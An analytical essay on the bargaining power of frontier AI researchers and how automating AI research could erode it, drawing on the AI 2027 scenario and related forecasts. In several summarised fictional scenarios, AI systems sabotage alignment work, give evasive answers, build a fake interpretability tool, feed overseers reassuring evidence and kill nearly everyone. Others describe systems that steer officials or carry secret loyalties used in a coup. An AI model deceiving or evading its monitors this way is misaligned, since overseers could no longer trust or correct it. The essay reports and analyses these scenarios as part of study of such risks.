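# The power of frontier AI researchers, and whether it survives the automation of their work

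## What power AI researchers have over their employers

A small number of frontier companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, depend on a fairly small group of researchers and engineers who design the models, run the training and decide which experiments get computing time. These people are hard to replace and rival companies compete hard to hire them, so they have an influence over company decisions that few employees elsewhere have. The companies are also building AI systems to do the research. If that works, the companies may stop needing these researchers and engineers, who may then lose their influence.

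### Who the researchers are, and how many

"Researchers" here means the scientists and engineers who train frontier models. It excludes the lawyers, salespeople and recruiters at these companies, so a company's headcount gives only an upper limit on its number of researchers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in all roles on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has to estimate current staff numbers at Anthropic and OpenAI because reported counts appear only sporadically.

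The technical report for V4, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has nearly 300 authors, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026), a commentary on departures from large technology firms. Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785, according to figures from the data provider People in AI, cited in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026). A few thousand people across all the frontier companies seems a fair, if rough, guess from numbers like these.

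The group that insiders consider hard to replace is much smaller. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early-2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number had grown. Eight sources gave Reuters figures from a few dozen to around a thousand, in a May 2025 report carried by Gulf Times. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, estimated perhaps a few hundred. These are all estimates from investors, journalists and unnamed insiders, and they differ partly because more people know how to build a model than have made an outsized contribution to one.

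Companies can't easily train more such people, because the work often requires doctoral-level knowledge, which takes years to acquire, and skill in running clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, as Brookings points out. Only a few employers can teach the second part, because learning it requires access to clusters of that size. In China, about a dozen companies can still afford to spend heavily on pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, according to a recruiter cited in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

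Much of the knowledge is also unwritten. Researchers talk of a "recipe", which covers how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which training route to take, and which small tricks matter. They learn it by running experiments that fail, and a single full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. A recruiter quoted there thinks about 200 people in all of China can lead large-scale pretraining. When one of them leaves, usually for a competitor, the employer loses what that person remembers about what failed. ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had worked on pretraining at Alibaba, in 2024, and 智能涌现 credits Zhou with ByteDance's rapid advance in models that handle images and video. But every move also takes the recipe to another company, and once many people know it, it gives none of them much power over their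 employer.

### Where their leverage comes from

Leverage is the ability to change someone's decision through a threat, spoken or unspoken, to harm their interests. If a chief executive drops a plan because the best researchers might quit, those researchers had leverage, even if none of them mentioned quitting.

Labour leverage comes from being needed for the work and hard to replace. Researchers use it when they resign or refuse a project, or threaten to do so. In the best-known case, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

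Employees have information leverage when they know something outsiders don't and would be believed if they disclosed it. For example, an employee who has seen internal test results can take them to a regulator or a journalist. It doesn't depend on scarce skill, so an average engineer with the right document has leverage that a brilliant one who never saw it lacks. But a secret works as a threat only until someone reveals it, and employers can punish employees who do. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees on October 1, 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

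Researchers can also use their public credibility to put pressure on their employers without revealing any secrets. When a respected researcher calls a company's plans reckless, lawmakers and possible recruits listen, partly because the researcher knows the field and partly because he or she may have money to lose. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies backed a petition on "pacing the frontier", which carried weight because of who signed it. In practice, people combine these forms of pressure. Jacob Coxon, for example, both withdrew labour and gave the public an insider's judgement by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacking its safety practices. Curi adds that several colleagues who still worked there then endorsed Coxon's concerns, which made them harder to dismiss as one person's grievance.

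People who run large organisations cannot carry out their orders themselves, so they need the cooperation of those who can. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie applied this idea to tyrants, arguing that they hold only the power their subjects lend them by obeying. In most companies, this dependence constrains executives very little, because they can replace whoever refuses. It constrains them more when replacements are scarce or many people refuse at once. An early example from Silicon Valley is the eight employees who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 and founded a competitor, Fairchild Semiconductor. Brookings acknowledges that employees' power is limited even in AI, because executives control the budgets, perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and others replace those who resign in frustration.

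### A simple measure of labour leverage

A rough formula gives labour leverage a size:

*labour leverage = share of research speed lost if the group leaves × time needed to replace the group × value of that time to the company*

Multiplying the share (a fraction) by the time (in months) and the value (in dollars per month of full-speed research) gives the amount in dollars that the company stands to lose if the group leaves. A purely self-interested company would therefore give up roughly that much at most to keep the group, whether in pay or in changed decisions.

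As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a month of full-speed research is worth $500 million to a lab, and twenty people run its pretraining. If all twenty left, research would slow by 30% for the six months it took to rebuild the team. The lab would lose 0.30 × 6 × $500 million, or $900 million, which is $45 million per person. If only one left, colleagues would cover most of the work, and research would slow by 1% for the four months it took to find a replacement. The lab would then lose 0.01 × 4 × $500 million, or $20 million. The loss per person is more than twice as large when the whole team leaves together, so researchers' power depends on their ability to organise as well as their skill.

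Suppose AI systems take over most of the team's work at the same invented lab, so that losing all twenty people would slow research by 3% for one month. The loss falls from $900 million to $15 million. But faster research could also make each month more valuable. At $5 billion a month, the loss would be $150 million, which is still enough to make an executive listen. Labour leverage is certain to disappear, whatever a month is worth, only when losing the team no longer slows research at all.

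The formula is crude because it treats the loss as constant until the replacements arrive and as zero afterwards. It also ignores damage to the people who stay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that departures interrupt projects and unsettle other employees. The formula also omits what a rival gains. 宁 argues that this gain drives the bidding, with a company offering what it would lose if a competitor took the person, so that the pay works as a kind of insurance.

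Outsiders do not know the true inputs for any lab, but there are hints that they are large. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $637 billion of computing commitments, with minimum payments due however much capacity it uses. Much of that computing serves customers, but the part that goes to research keeps costing money when research slows. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called team stability the company's biggest risk, ahead of money and other resources. When Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left in August 2026 with three other researchers to start a company, the market value of Google's parent, Alphabet, fell that day by more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion), according to 万. The one-day fall is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to what the departures suggested about Google rather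 than to the loss of four people. Stronger evidence is that Google tried hard to keep them and, after failing, planned to invest in their new company.

### Pay as evidence of scarcity

In 2025 top engineers at big technology companies earned on average $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in shares a year, according to Gulf Times. The most sought-after AI researchers already earned far more. Digital Watch's *Silicon Valley fights over AI elite* describes OpenAI retention deals with $2 million in bonuses and $20 million or more in shares, some of which required researchers to stay only one year. It also describes packages of $20 million a year at Google DeepMind.

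Then Meta set out to staff a new "superintelligence" laboratory, and the offers jumped. Apple's head of AI models, Ruoming Pang, moved to Meta for hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package with bonuses reportedly worth $1.5 billion but joined the company a few months later, as *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* recounts. These figures come from press reports and usually combine several years of pay, and the parties dispute them. Altman and an Anthropic co-founder said Meta was making offers on the scale of $100 million, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size.

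High pay now seems to have spread well beyond a few stars. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That average covers all staff, so it doesn't show what researchers earn. In China, ChinaTechNews reports that packages for elite specialists have reached 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year, and 智能涌现 reports packages above 100 million yuan for a few people on each company's model team. An algorithm researcher at a large Chinese firm said that ordinary researchers now treat 2 million yuan as the baseline, double the figure a year earlier.

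High pay mostly shows that these researchers are hard to replace, but it also reflects how much cash their employers have. 宁 adds that the premium belongs to whichever position is currently the bottleneck, so a person's pay changes if the bottleneck moves, even though the person has not changed. Meta lost 785 research scientists in a year and hired nearly as many, so it does not depend heavily on the typical one. Together with the very high pay of a few people, this suggests that mostly the top researchers have individual bargaining power.

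### How researchers are paid in shares

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in that quarter, $1.1 billion of it in stock, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026). This kind of pay is called equity, and it gives employees shares, or rights to shares, in their employer. If the company's value doubles, so does the value of the shares.

Employees usually gain ownership of their promised shares gradually, on a schedule called vesting. Someone promised $4 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years, owns $1 million after a year and forfeits the other $3 million by quitting then. Vesting therefore makes it more expensive to carry out a threat to leave. Researchers with the rarest skills have negotiated some relief from this. Google DeepMind has sped up vesting for its top people, so they can leave sooner without losing as much.

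Employees who own shares in a private company can't sell them on a public market, but they can sometimes sell them for cash in an arranged sale called a tender offer. In February 2026 Anthropic launched one worth $5 billion to $6 billion, open to current and former employees, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Without such a sale, the wealth exists only on paper, at a price set by the last investors. 宁 also warns that ordinary employees' options can become worthless when a larger company hires away a startup's leaders and leaves the startup behind.

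The other way for staff to sell their shares is through a stock-market listing, also called an initial public offering or IPO. The company sells shares to the public, and afterwards anyone can trade them on an exchange, though staff often have to wait before selling theirs. Anthropic applied to list on the Nasdaq exchange in October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before such a sale, provides for a special class of stock for employees other than the founders. This stock carries no claim on profits, but it gives them votes on certain limited matters, which adds a small formal say to the informal power they already have.

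### Two open questions

Some researchers told Axios they think the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running out, because AI systems may come to do more of the work of improving AI. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, depicts researchers losing influence in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. But OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If researchers' power does not survive automation, they have to win what they want from their employers before it arrives. If some of their power does survive, it matters which part, since a person can lose a job to a machine and still know a secret or have the public's trust.

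It is also unclear whom this power would serve. Brookings expects employees to care more than executives about the risks of AI, and to have less incentive to maximise the value of the stock. That was reasonable in early 2025, but stock has since become the largest part of what Anthropic spends on its staff, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that new hires are coming for the money rather than the mission. A team that can cost its employer $900 million by walking out can use that threat to delay a dangerous model, or to rush a profitable one to market before its members sell their shares.

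## How the AI 2027 scenario shows researchers becoming onlookers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which the researchers at an AI company go from managing teams of AI systems to watching them work. The scenario, published in April 2025, forecasts how the world might reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland was a top-ranked forecaster, and Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research. Their co-authors were Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

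The five wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about how a crisis might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up the research itself, and the authors consider their forecasts for that period much less grounded. That is also when the researchers become onlookers, so this part of the story depends heavily on the authors' judgement.

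AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a company invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain's successive AI models are called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and AI 2027 tracks how much each speeds up research with a *research progress multiplier*. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, which means it makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 assumes account for about half of AI progress, with the other half coming from more computing power.

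### How the authors have moved their dates

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began, and that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, and that other members of the team expected the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance that things would go at least that fast.

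The dates then moved later before moving earlier again. In July 2025 the team pushed back its median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of a company's best engineer faster and more cheaply, by a year and a half. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and they later raised that to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone, the "automated coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the authors' nonprofit. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts only slightly. The AI Futures Project then put the pace at 70–90% of the story's.

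The newest revision is much more abrupt. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the story's original year, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Their main reason was an outside assessment of how fast Anthropic is progressing. From it they calculate that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts it five months ahead of the story. In August, the chance of progress speeding up this much by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They changed their forecast this much in three months, mostly because of one report about one company, so they could change it again.

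### From January to September 2027

In January 2027 OpenBrain is training Agent-2, which triples the company's rate of algorithmic progress. Agent-2 designs and carries out experiments almost as well as the top human experts, but its research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Each researcher comes to manage a team of AIs. This may even add to a researcher's power at first, because a company that loses the researcher also loses whatever direction that person gave the team.

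OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, and only a small group, the "silo", knows everything it can do. The silo contains the team that works on the model, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and, unknown to the rest, Chinese spies. Information leverage therefore begins to concentrate in a few people several months before most of the staff lose their labour leverage.

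By March, OpenBrain has automated coding. It runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because coding was not the only thing limiting research. OpenBrain keeps its engineers to manage the AIs and for their research taste. Taste has been hard to train into a model because there are few examples to learn from and it takes a long time to find out whether an experiment was a good choice. OpenBrain is now trying to automate this skill too, by giving large groups of Agent-3 copies a few hundred chips and some research problems and rewarding them for impressive progress.

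In May 2027, the Department of Defense requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-Americans, some people with suspect political views and some who sympathise with AI safety. It removes the last group for fear that they might become whistleblowers, insiders who disclose danger or wrongdoing to the authorities or the public. AI 2027 judges this loss of staff "only somewhat costly", since AI does so much of the work. So when a company depends less on its researchers' labour, their power to expose danger can weaken too. A company that fired its worried researchers in 2025 would have slowed its own research, but OpenBrain can now fire the people most likely to speak out without slowing its research much.

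Most of the staff can't usefully contribute by June. Some don't realise this and do harm by micromanaging their AI teams, while others watch the performance figures climb. The best researchers still add something through their taste and planning, but when they propose an idea, the AIs often reply at once with a report showing that they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. These researchers wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. They work ever longer hours, in shifts around the clock, because they know that "these are the last few months that their labor matters".

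In July, OpenBrain sells the public a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. In August, the White House has OpenBrain's employees wiretapped to protect the company's secrets. The wiretaps catch the last Chinese spy, and they would presumably also make employees hesitate to call a journalist.

Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about 50 times human speed. The staff "can barely follow along". AI 2027 compares the staff's relationship with the AIs to the board of directors' relationship with OpenBrain. A board has formal authority over a company but depends on management to tell it what is going on, and the staff now depend in the same way on the systems they are supposed to direct.

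All of this takes nine months, though AI 2027 says it could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. At the slowest speed, the three months between June and September would become 15 months. The staff would still become onlookers, but they would have more than a year in which they knew what was coming and could still do something about it.

### What a walkout would cost OpenBrain

Nobody at OpenBrain goes on strike, but the story contains enough numbers to estimate what a strike would do. In June the multiplier is 10, and the authors estimate that removing all the human researchers would slow research by 50%:

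*10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5*

If every researcher walked out, the AIs alone would still make progress five times as fast as the human staff could without AI. Two years earlier, the same walkout would have more or less stopped the company's research.

Halving progress is still a serious threat, though. A multiplier of 10 means OpenBrain makes ten months of ordinary progress every month, and the walkout would take away five of them. In January the whole company, people and AIs together, made only three. The staff do a smaller share of the work in June than they did in January, but the total has grown so much that they could withhold a larger amount. If OpenBrain's leaders care about progress in absolute terms, the staff's leverage may be greatest in the last few months before their labour stops mattering.

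Reaching the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone in Lifland and colleagues' newer forecasts would not prove that human researchers had lost their labour leverage. A company reaches it, roughly, when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. OpenBrain might pass that test in June 2027, two months before the scenario reaches its own version of the milestone. Its AIs alone have a multiplier of 5, where 1 is the speed of its existing staff without AI, so a team of the world's best would have to be five times as fast as that staff to match the AIs. Yet losing the staff would still halve the company's speed.

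By August OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. The authors give no new figure for what the human researchers add, so carrying over the 50% from June is an assumption. It is probably generous to the staff, since the AIs have improved in the meantime. This is what a walkout would do in August at different levels of dependence:

| Speed lost in the walkout | OpenBrain's multiplier afterwards | Lead over DeepCent's multiplier of 10 |
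|---|---|---|
| 0% (no walkout) | 25 | 15 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 |
| 50% (the June figure) | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 10 | 0 |

If the walkout halved OpenBrain's pace, the company would still be moving faster than its Chinese rival and would keep its lead, but its speed advantage would shrink by five sixths.

The comparison is rough because each multiplier measures a company's pace against its own pace without AI, so comparing them assumes that both companies would otherwise move equally fast. *AI 2027* also puts DeepCent at half of OpenBrain's pace in August, in which case OpenBrain would be level with DeepCent after losing 50% of its pace.

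The threat of a walkout would be stronger if competitors were closer behind. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain has two strong competitors only one month behind. The project considered this closer to how the industry looked at the start of 2026. If a walkout halved OpenBrain's speed, a competitor one month behind that kept up OpenBrain's old pace would catch up in two months, or sooner if it hired the people who had left.

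So OpenBrain's researchers still have leverage in the summer of 2027, but the story never shows them using it. The race with China may explain this, because although it makes a walkout more damaging to the company, it also gives the staff a reason not to stage one. OpenBrain has also removed some of the people who might have organised a walkout.

### The leak and the protest

Employees affect events twice in October, after most of them have stopped being useful to the research.

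The first case involves the alignment team, which is responsible for making sure the AI pursues the goals OpenBrain intends. In September, Agent-3 discovers that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks with random noise added to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also pick up a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover. The human researchers circulate a memo arguing that Agent-4 may be working against the company, and the safety team asks the leadership to stop using it and go back to Agent-3. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

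Then a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The public hears about Agent-4 for the first time and reacts with a huge backlash. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of government representatives and company leaders to manage OpenBrain jointly. Officials were already nervous about the speed of progress and the company's growing power, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots feed the backlash, so the leak isn't the only cause. But the safety team had failed to persuade the leadership in private, and within weeks of the leak the government has a formal role in running the company.

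The staff have lost most of the leverage their labour gave them, but the whistleblower still has leverage from inside information. That could easily have been lost too. OpenBrain had tried to get rid of likely whistleblowers in May and evidently missed at least one. The humans also depended on Agent-3 to find the first warning signs. If Agent-3 had missed them or not reported them, there might have been no memo to leak.

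In the second case, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but "backs off after intense employee protests". This is the only time in the story that the staff win something by acting together. It resembles the revolt of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, but OpenAI depended on the people who threatened to leave, while OpenBrain hardly depends on its staff by October 2027. AI 2027 doesn't explain why the protests work. The White House may fear a public fight when AI is already unpopular, or it may need the cooperation of people who understand the systems, even if they no longer improve them. In either case, the staff's power would not come from doing the research.

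The leak gives the public information that it needs and that the company was withholding, while the protest protects the company's chief executive from an elected government. The chief executive then pretends to be neutral about Agent-4 while proposing extra training and monitoring that would let OpenBrain carry on at almost full speed. The staff have therefore helped save the job of someone who works against what the safety team is asking for.

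### Who decides, and what happens next

The concerned researchers urge the Oversight Committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and some executives argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up America's lead. Neither group of researchers has a vote. *AI 2027* then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending, so the decision is reversed if two members switch sides.

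The memo leaks in both endings, so the leak puts the question on the agenda but does not settle it. In the slowdown ending, AI 2027 attributes the vote to public pressure and the committee members' own fear of misalignment, the danger that the AI has goals its developers did not intend. The researchers contributed to both, but could not guarantee that either would be enough.

#### The race ending

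In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. The worried members of the safety team "have no recourse". They keep looking for evidence, but the silo has only about 10 experienced alignment researchers and 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working at 60 times human speed. When they ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it tells them that the work is too complicated for humans and gives confusing answers. The company ignores their urgent memos, as it has ignored earlier ones.

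Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, which is loyal to it and better at office politics than any group of humans. Agent-5 makes sure that the committee sees reassuring evidence and no alarming evidence. It also builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely declares those thoughts harmless. People who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists. This removes the basis of information leverage, because whistleblowers can only reveal what they have found out. The researchers are the first group to become onlookers. The executives and officials who used to overrule them lose their power about a year later. By 2028 they almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone.

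#### The slowdown ending

Some human researchers become essential again in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment experts, which gives it about five times as much expertise as it had before. They isolate copies of Agent-4 so they cannot coordinate, and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies again claim that the work is too hard for humans to follow, but the experts keep asking, and the copies start to contradict each other. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries about how AI minds work so that it could make its successor loyal to itself, and shuts it down.

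The enlarged team explores dozens of approaches and argues over which is best. They choose to make the AI reason in plain English, without training it to make those thoughts look good. The resulting model, Safer-1, has a multiplier of only 20, against 70 for Agent-4, but the team can see when it is plotting. Hundreds more alignment researchers join over the following weeks and help develop Safer-2, which is both aligned and more capable.

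By December, AIs are doing all the AI research in both the US and China. People are still needed to judge whether an AI is telling the truth, because OpenBrain can't leave that to an AI it doesn't trust. This gives leverage mainly to safety researchers, and only because the committee voted to check. A company that doesn't want to check has little need for them. Their leverage may not last either, since the team is working towards models that people can trust with less supervision.

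The other researchers in the United States lose the option of leaving for a comparable employer, which had helped to make them powerful. The US government shuts down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors, sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and merges their leaders and many of their staff into it.

Control stays with the Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals. At the launch, Alexander described the result as rule by a "double-digit number" of technology oligarchs and members of the executive branch, too divided to be crushingly dictatorial. Astral Codex Ten calls it a kind of "technofeudalism".

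Even here, the researchers restrain the committee in two small ways. Some of its members fantasise about giving the AIs a secret loyalty to themselves, but they are put off partly because they would have to deceive the alignment team, which can now read the AI's thoughts and has a good chance of noticing. In March 2028, the committee has to decide who may use its best model as an election adviser. It gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because of "the implicit threat of whistleblowing". AI 2027 does not say who might blow the whistle, but the threat influences the committee five months after the original leak, without anyone having to carry it out.

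AI 2027 recommends neither of its endings. Axios reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power over more companies and countries. More openness would make outsiders less dependent on whistleblowers, and having more companies would give researchers other places to work.

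### A version without the researchers

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contains a shorter story in which staff play no part. In 2029 a fictional American company, Apex AI, builds an AI that matches human scientists at research. The US government then puts all American AI development under an Oversight Council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

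This matters more than the votes. When the President proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a competitor, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives' AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and control what the other members see.

Both stories put a small committee of executives and officials in charge, and in both the people who control the AI's advice can steer that committee. The main difference for employees is whether anyone outside the leadership can see what is happening. At OpenBrain, human researchers can still read the warning signs in September 2027 and write them down. At Apex, the AI systems favour the company so subtly that less advanced models cannot detect it. People who ask their own AI advisers about the merger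 are told that it is in the national interest, but most of those advisers run on models from the two merging companies. An Apex engineer would therefore have to discover the problem before being able to warn the public.

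## The case that researchers lose their power once AI research is automated

*AI 2027* and the story of Apex AI both rest on an argument that could be right even if their dates are wrong. A company listens to its researchers because it would lose something if they left. Once AI systems can do all of the researchers' work, the company loses nothing when they leave, so they can no longer threaten it by resigning. In the formula for labour leverage, the share of research speed lost when researchers leave falls to zero. The company's owners then need computing power, which they can buy, and a few managers to direct the AI systems.

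In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely tells researchers that they spend their time trying to make themselves obsolete, and that if they succeed, "your leverage goes away first, then ours". Companies could then buy chips to replace the workers who are now the most expensive and the hardest to replace. When Lovely wrote, there was growing talk that this would happen that year. He thought it would take longer, but urged researchers to think about what they could do with their leverage while they still had it.

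Lovely expects researchers to win some disputes with their employer but lose the biggest one. He thinks they have a lot of influence over whether it signs a contract with the Pentagon, but can't turn it away from automating everyone's work, because that is its main goal. This fits the formula, because a company might give up a contract to keep its best researchers if they are worth more to it than the contract. It would hardly give up building more capable AI to keep them, since that is what it employs them for.

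A company may also break any promise researchers win once it stops needing them. Companies have broken promises even while they still depended on their staff. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work a person can. Lovely reports that the board met only once. So researchers who expect to lose their leverage would do better to ask for something outsiders can enforce, such as a law or a right of inspection, than for an assurance from the chief executive.

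Stock-market listings may reduce researchers' power before automation does. A listed company answers to many outside shareholders, who may object when safety work delays a profitable product. This makes some of the researchers' demands more expensive to grant, but it doesn't make researchers easier to replace, and the company still loses as much as before if they leave. Shareholders may even be alarmed by departures, as Alphabet's seem to have been when Jeff Dean left. Nobody can say with much confidence that researchers have, for instance, twelve months left, because the date of automation is unknown and shareholder pressure would probably build gradually.

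### What leaders can do when nobody can refuse

Researchers also restrain their employers without threatening to leave, because they can refuse particular tasks and see what the company is doing. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that automation would remove these restraints too. Like La Boétie, they observe that even dictators depend on other people's cooperation. AI systems loyal to one person could replace soldiers, civil servants and workers.

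The same could happen inside an AI company. Many employees now have access to its strongest models, including versions with few safety restrictions, because their work requires it. If AI does the research, the company can limit that access to its senior leaders. They could then develop better models without involving anyone else, and hide how capable those models were.

Today a chief executive who wanted to make a major model secretly loyal to him would need a lot of technical help, and someone would probably notice. Forethought illustrates how this could change with a fictional scenario in which Dr Nathan Reeves, the head of a government project, gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He orders them to build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, including those the military deploys. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves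 has combat robots surround the White House.

For this to work, the AI systems have to obey. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect them to be slavishly loyal by default, and think there will be pressure to make them follow laws and ethical norms. In another of their examples, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical orders as well as illegal ones, but management successfully argues that this would reduce productivity. Engineers have the best chance of winning that dispute while the company still needs them, and if they win, the AI will keep refusing some orders after they leave.

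### Why their power may peak just before it vanishes

Suppose a research project has ten steps, each of which takes a person one week and can start only when the previous step ends. A lab that runs one project at a time finishes one every ten weeks. If AI does nine of the steps almost instantly, the lab finishes about one a week, and its speed depends almost entirely on the step a person still does.

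If the people who do that step stay away for four weeks and nobody else can do it, the lab now loses four projects, whereas before automation it would have lost less than half a project.

| Steps done by AI | Weeks per project | Projects lost in a four-week absence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | almost none | 0 |

Fewer people hold this power as automation advances. When people do all ten steps of a project, specialists in any one of them can hold it up. Once nine steps are automated, only the people who do the remaining step can. In AI research, that step may well be choosing what to investigate. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, as the economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

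Managers also find it hard to tell when someone is withholding good judgement. Workers who voted to unionise at Google DeepMind in Britain have considered "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly, but keep making minor updates so that managers didn't notice. This could work while managers can't tell whether a researcher is holding back a good idea or hasn't had one, but it stops working when an AI system can supply the idea.

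Researchers may start to lose leverage before AI takes over the last step, because the company can wait. Suppose researchers leave for four weeks and the company would otherwise finish one project a week. If it expects to automate the last step in two weeks, it loses two projects instead of four. If automation is a day away, it loses almost nothing. A company that sees automation coming therefore has less and less reason to make concessions, even though its researchers are still doing essential work. Researchers who wait to act until they matter most to the project could have little leverage left by then.

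### What the economic models assume

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory describes this kind of bottleneck, in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. The theory is named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to automation by multiplying together the quality of every task.

For example, if people do ten tasks at 90% of perfect quality, the product's quality is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Doing one of those tasks perfectly would raise it to about 39%. If machines do the other nine tasks perfectly, the same improvement raises quality from 90% to 100%. The improvement is then worth more than twice as much, and the remaining worker has more time to make it because they have fewer tasks to do. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can therefore rise while automation is only partial.

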